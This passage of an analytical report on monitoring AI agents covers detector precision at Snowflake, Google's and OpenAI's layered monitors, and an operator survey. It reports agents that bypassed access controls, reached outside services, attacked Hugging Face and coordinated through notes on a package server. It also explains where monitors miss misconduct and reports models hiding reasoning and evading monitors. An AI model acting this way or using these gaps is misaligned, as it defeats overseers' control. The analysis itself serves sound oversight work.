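Either group could plausibly return first. A scheduled agent that checks in every four hours should be back within four hours of the restart. A person watching for the restart could be back within minutes, but one who is asleep might take ten hours. People's behaviour and agents' schedules could therefore explain almost any order of return. Li's two time windows gave opposite orders, and Li took both as support for the paper's labels. A prediction made before looking at the data, such as "80% of regular accounts will return within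 one scheduled interval", would have properly tested those labels.

How a site reopens also matters. If owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, the accounts with the most attentive owners would return first, even if those owners never wrote a post.

The outage can also distort the labels. A common measure of regularity is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts, divided by their average. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. If it has ten four-hour gaps and the outage adds a 44-hour gap, the average rises to 7.6 hours, the standard deviation to 11.5 hours, and the score to 1.5, which would usually count as very irregular. Anyone who repeats the analysis should calculate rhythm only from posts before the shutdown, and then use the labels to see which agents came back.

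Even a cleaner version of this test would have no comparison group, since the shutdown affected every account.

### A network with no earlier normal

Moltbook opened in late January 2026, so there is no earlier period to compare its first weeks with. Many of the datasets also cover short periods. One listed in *The Moltbook Files* (2026) has about 44,000 posts, all from January 27 to 31.

Suppose a dataset covers the network's first 17 days. The opening week of a social network is probably its least typical, so it would be a poor baseline for comparison with the last week. The members also change. If 1,000 early accounts write hostile posts 10% of the time, and 3,000 accounts that join later do so 30% of the time, the overall share rises from 10% to 25% although no account has changed its behaviour. Following the same accounts through the whole period would avoid this error, but 17 days contain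 only two full weeks, which is too few to tell a weekly cycle from a trend.

A short dataset is more useful for comparisons that don't need an earlier baseline. It can show how accounts differ from each other at the same time, how they respond to events with known dates, such as a change in the site's instructions, and whether they become more alike as they interact. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the network's overall content stabilised quickly, but individual agents changed little and mostly did not become more alike through interaction. No group of agents had a lasting influence over the rest.

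The same paper found that feedback from other agents did little to change what an agent posted. *MoltNet* found that agents posted more after one of their posts received many upvotes. These findings could both be right, since an agent can post more often without changing what it writes about. *The Moltbook Files* mentions other work in which agents shifted towards the kind of content that got upvotes, which is harder to reconcile with the first finding. To settle this, researchers would have to apply both measures of content to the same accounts over the same days, and check that the accounts' owners had not read the votes and changed the instructions themselves.

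## What operators report: alerts, false alarms and surveys

Unlike outsiders, companies that run agents can check an alarm against the full transcripts and the original requests, and they can ask the employee who started the agent. Few have published what they found, and several of those that did also sell monitoring tools.

### Snowflake's flagged sessions

Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for other companies, built a detector that reads an agent's whole session, from the request to the effects of the tool calls. It ran the detector on a frozen copy of its own internal data. Reviewers then examined 610 of the flagged sessions.

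| Reviewers' verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

The precision was therefore about 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 5%. Even if all 28 open cases turned out to be real, precision would rise only to 8%. Precision this low is common when misconduct is rare (the base-rate problem).

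Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Reviewers had to use the original request, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome to identify harmless sessions, because neither the type of action nor the model's confidence was a good guide. They checked who had set the goal, whether the work stayed within its limits and whether it had any real effect. For example, listing every account on a server is part of an agent's job if someone asked it for an account audit, but not if they asked it to speed up a slow query.

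Snowflake warns that these results don't measure accuracy in production. One reason is that the detector selected the sessions, so nobody can count the cases it missed. Suppose it had screened 50,000 sessions and reviewers found nothing wrong in 300 of the unflagged ones. As many as 1% of the unflagged sessions could still be missed cases, or about 490, compared with 21 confirmed cases. Snowflake doesn't give the total number of sessions, so the detector's false alarm rate is unknown too.

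It also mentions 98.2% accuracy for fast models that it plans to use. But if one session in 1,000 is bad, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate.

Snowflake describes trials of a two-stage system in which a small model screens every run and a stronger model assesses the suspicious ones with more context. One trial covered about 6,000 sessions by staff who attack the company's systems to test their security. The system found risky activity by every tester, but raised no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. That is the right result if they all kept to their authorised tests, but it doesn't show whether the system would have flagged a tester who went further.

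The other trial covered about 12,000 runs by engineers, whom Snowflake used as a control group. The system flagged three people. Two were doing ordinary development work that looked like a network scan. In the third case, an agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared workspace. The control group's logs therefore included real misconduct, which would have contaminated any baseline that treated them as normal work.

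The figures of one correct flag out of three and 21 out of 610 are not directly comparable, because the first is a count of people and the second is a count of sessions.

Three language models also read every run in the trials, including those the system had cleared, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. This is a sensible way to look for missed cases, but if all three models overlook the same problem, they will agree and nobody will review the run.

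Snowflake now runs the system on about 18,000 internal runs a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36 a day.

### What a cheap first layer cannot pass on

Reading every run closely takes a lot of compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Operators therefore often screen all activity with a method that uses little compute, then run a more compute-intensive model only on whatever looks unusual.

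Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a three-layer detection system. The first layer uses statistical tests and small machine-learning models to scan all traffic and filter out most ordinary activity. In the second, a language model reads the outliers and gives a verdict with an explanation. The third examines individual tool calls when a case needs a closer look.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of a user who asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The session may contain no errors or obvious rule violations, but the statistical layer flags it for the number of calls and the repetition. The language model classifies the exchange as systematic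 scraping, reports a critical case of resource exhaustion with a probability of 95%, and suggests limiting how often the user can call the tool.

A warehouse manager doing an annual stock check could produce the same calls. The example omits whether the user was entitled to access the whole catalogue, which is the kind of fact that settled most of Snowflake's cases. The 95% score is also hard to interpret without knowing how many findings with that score are real.

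Sessions that look statistically ordinary never reach the language model. If the inventory agent had made a single call to fetch a supplier's confidential prices, the number of calls would have been normal. The language model might have flagged the session, but it wouldn't have received it. The statistical first layer would also miss misconduct spread thinly over many weeks, a job divided among many agents, and anything the agents had been doing since before the baseline began. Google's overview doesn't list the measures this layer uses, but any statistical screen will miss sessions that are normal on all of its measures.

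Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions are bad. The first layer passes on 60 of them, along with 2% of the good sessions, or about 2,000. The language model flags 95% of the bad sessions it receives and 1% of the good ones. The operator gets 57 real alarms and 20 false ones, a precision of 74%. The system misses 43 bad sessions, but 40 of those never reached the language model, so even a perfect model would find only three more.

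Google's product covers only agents built with its Python kit and running on its platform, with their logs stored in the United States. The operator must also switch it on for each agent before it analyses that agent's logs.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) presents a four-layer system that partly deals with the missed sessions. In the first layer, probes check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear still goes to the next layer. OpenAI says it does this because it is still testing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

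Each real case in a 5% sample represents about 20 in the unflagged traffic. If the later layers confirmed two cases, the best estimate would be 40, but the true number could be from about 5 to 145. Sampling also misses any misconduct that the later layers don't recognise. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how much its monitoring missed in real traffic.

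A low number of alerts may mean that the monitor didn't cover the right agents. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* reports that, in the five months to March 2026, OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. It raised no alerts of the highest severity and about 1,000 moderate ones, which is less than one per 10,000 runs. Many of the moderate alerts came from deliberate tests. But OpenAI's monitors did not cover the security tests from which its agents attacked Hugging Face a few months later.

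Even a correct alert can have the wrong severity. On September 20, an agent in a closed OpenAI training environment reached an outside chatbot while trying to identify the author of a blog post. The monitors detected this within about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI then found similar cases whose severity its monitors had rated too low. In some, the agent had contacted outside services, which was the violation that mattered, but the monitors took its failure to get the information it wanted as a sign that it hadn't got out.

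### What security teams say about normal behaviour

Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring, surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees and published the results in November 2026. IT Brew reports that 43.6% of them had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour.

Respondents were sharply divided on how well their organisations could establish and maintain such baselines. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that nearly half chose "not at all effective", about two in five chose "very" or "extremely effective", and little more than a tenth fell in between. Companies with a few agents on fixed tasks may find this much easier than companies with many agents on varied ones. Respondents may also have had different ideas of what counts as a baseline.

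| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Behavioural baselining is mostly or comprehensively operational | 87% |
| We rely on anomaly detection to a major or extensive degree | 81% |
| We keep baselines for user sign-ins | 76% |
| We are better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by non-human accounts than by people | 72% |
| We keep baselines for AI agents | About 50% |

Some of these answers are hard to reconcile. If 87% of respondents call baselining operational and only half have baselines for agents, at least 37% call it operational but have no baseline for agents. At least 22% feel better prepared for non-human accounts than for people but have no baseline for agents. Sampling error for a survey of this size is about four percentage points, which is too small to explain these gaps.

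Many respondents may have been thinking mainly of their staff when they called baselining operational. When they compared people with non-human accounts, they may have been thinking of an account that runs the same backup every night. Such an account is easier to predict than a person, unlike an agent that chooses its own steps.

Just over half of respondents said their organisations typically needed at least four hours to investigate and fix an anomaly after detecting it. The question covered all kinds of anomalies, so the answers don't show how long agent alarms take. If each of Snowflake's 36 daily flags took an analyst four hours, the company would need 18 people working on them full time. Short-lived agents may be especially hard to investigate. One security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A team might see the network traffic from such an agent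 without knowing which agent caused it.

Abnormal AI sells behavioural monitoring, so it benefits from a report that the need is large and unmet. The survey found that 43% of respondents planned to put most of their behavioural monitoring investment into AI agents, more than three times as many as chose any other area. Patricia Titus, a security executive at the company, told IT Brew that current tools lean towards human behaviour and that many companies lack a good inventory of their agents. Her advice to list every agent and give each one an owner is sound whatever product a company buys, because nobody can build a baseline for agents they don't know about.

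### OpenAI's search through its old logs

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began searching the records of its earlier training and test runs for other cases. The records came to about 50 petabytes, according to the company's update of September 30, 2026, quoted in Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. The review used about 7,000 graphics processors and cost more than half a million dollars a day. After a broad search, AI models narrow the results in three passes, and people investigate each remaining case. This is layered monitoring applied to past records, so the later passes can't recover anything the broad search missed.

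By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It sends a notice if an agent bypassed security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of a service, and says it prefers to notify when in doubt. The cases range from agents that used exposed passwords to agents that posted spam on other people's websites, so a notice doesn't mean that an agent saw private information. The Hugging Face attack remained the most severe case found, according to Reuters (*OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, in The Standard).

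The review was still running in October, and OpenAI expected it to take months and produce more notices. On October 2, the company disclosed that in June its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical bushfire data. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, says this was the sixth Australian government site to receive a notice. OpenAI had found the case on September 29 and informed the state after a 48-hour review. It took much longer to report an earlier case, in which an agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on June 18. OpenAI found that case on August 11 and told the Australian government on September 10.

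The number of notices can't show whether misconduct was increasing. OpenAI is working backwards through its records month by month, so recent months will at first appear to have more cases because reviewers have finished searching them. A chart of notices by the date OpenAI sent them would mostly show the pace of the review. To find a trend, an analyst would need the date of each case and the number of agent-hours in each fully searched month. The mix of tasks also affects who receives notices. OpenAI says government and university sites appear partly because research agents look for authoritative sources.

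Counts from different sources may not match either. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI's figure is the number of organisations affected, and one incident can affect several.

### Baselines, written boundaries or stated reasoning

People who build and study monitors disagree about what a monitor should compare an agent's behaviour with. Those who rely on learned baselines argue that nobody can list every kind of misconduct in advance. OpenAI's agents began to cooperate by leaving notes on a package server, and few security teams would have thought to write a rule against that.

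OpenAI uses a related method to look for unlisted problems in ChatGPT. AI judges find past conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then check whether the model's behaviour could explain the change. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain problems, so they are a useful place to look, although most will still be harmless if problems are rare.

Chetan Arora of Monash University thinks the limits set for an agent matter more. "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," Arora told The Indian Express. Arora argues that without a written boundary, companies will keep adding dashboards that check agents against a vague idea of good behaviour. On this view, a general rule that agents must work alone would have covered the notes on the package server, so nobody needed to foresee them.

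Arora also suggests a specific warning sign: an agent is refused access and then tries another way in, as the agent in the Medicare case did. A rule based on this sign would also flag harmless behaviour, such as an agent that can't open a paid article and then reads a free copy on the author's website. In the earlier example, 100 agents had 840 denied requests in an ordinary week. If they tried another route after half of those, the rule would raise 420 alarms a week. The rule would have to specify which other routes are acceptable.

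Snowflake's results support Arora's view of how to judge alarms, since most of the flagged sessions were cleared because they were authorised. The results don't show that written rules would have found the 21 confirmed cases. Arora acknowledges that monitors are likely to miss slow, persistent attempts and coordination between agents, and says that none of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack looked suspicious individually. That last claim is doubtful, because OpenAI's reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions when it read the recorded runs one at a time.

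The two approaches can work together. Google plans to let customers write detectors in ordinary language, combine them with fixed rules and test them on past traffic. Such a test will show how many alarms a rule would have raised, but it will show how much the rule misses only if someone has already identified the bad sessions in that traffic.

Another approach is to read the agent's stated reasoning, which OpenAI argues can reveal a model's goals and its reasons for acting. In the inventory example, it might show whether the agent was compiling a stock list or copying the catalogue for some other purpose. The method depends on the reasoning staying informative. A model penalised in training for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour, so OpenAI tries not to put strong training pressure directly on the reasoning.

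This source of evidence is getting weaker. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. If monitorability declines as much in the next generations, the company expects to have much less confidence that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows. Watching only actions isn't an easy solution, because in the same report, recent models told to escape weak simulated sandboxes evaded an action-only monitor more often than earlier ones had.

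A better standard of comparison would fix only some of the failures operators have reported. According to The Indian Express, METR found that monitoring can fail because an action is outside the monitor's criteria, never reaches the monitor, evades detection or is wrongly cleared by a human reviewer. OpenAI's monitors never received the actions of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI staff had let an earlier test continue after an alert. A different baseline, rule or way of reading agents' reasoning would not have prevented either failure.

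An operator could compare the three approaches by running them on the same logs and having people read a random sample of the sessions that none of them flagged. METR may soon be able to do this at OpenAI. Under an agreement announced in November, it will assess the company's monitoring, focusing on its largest reinforcement learning run.
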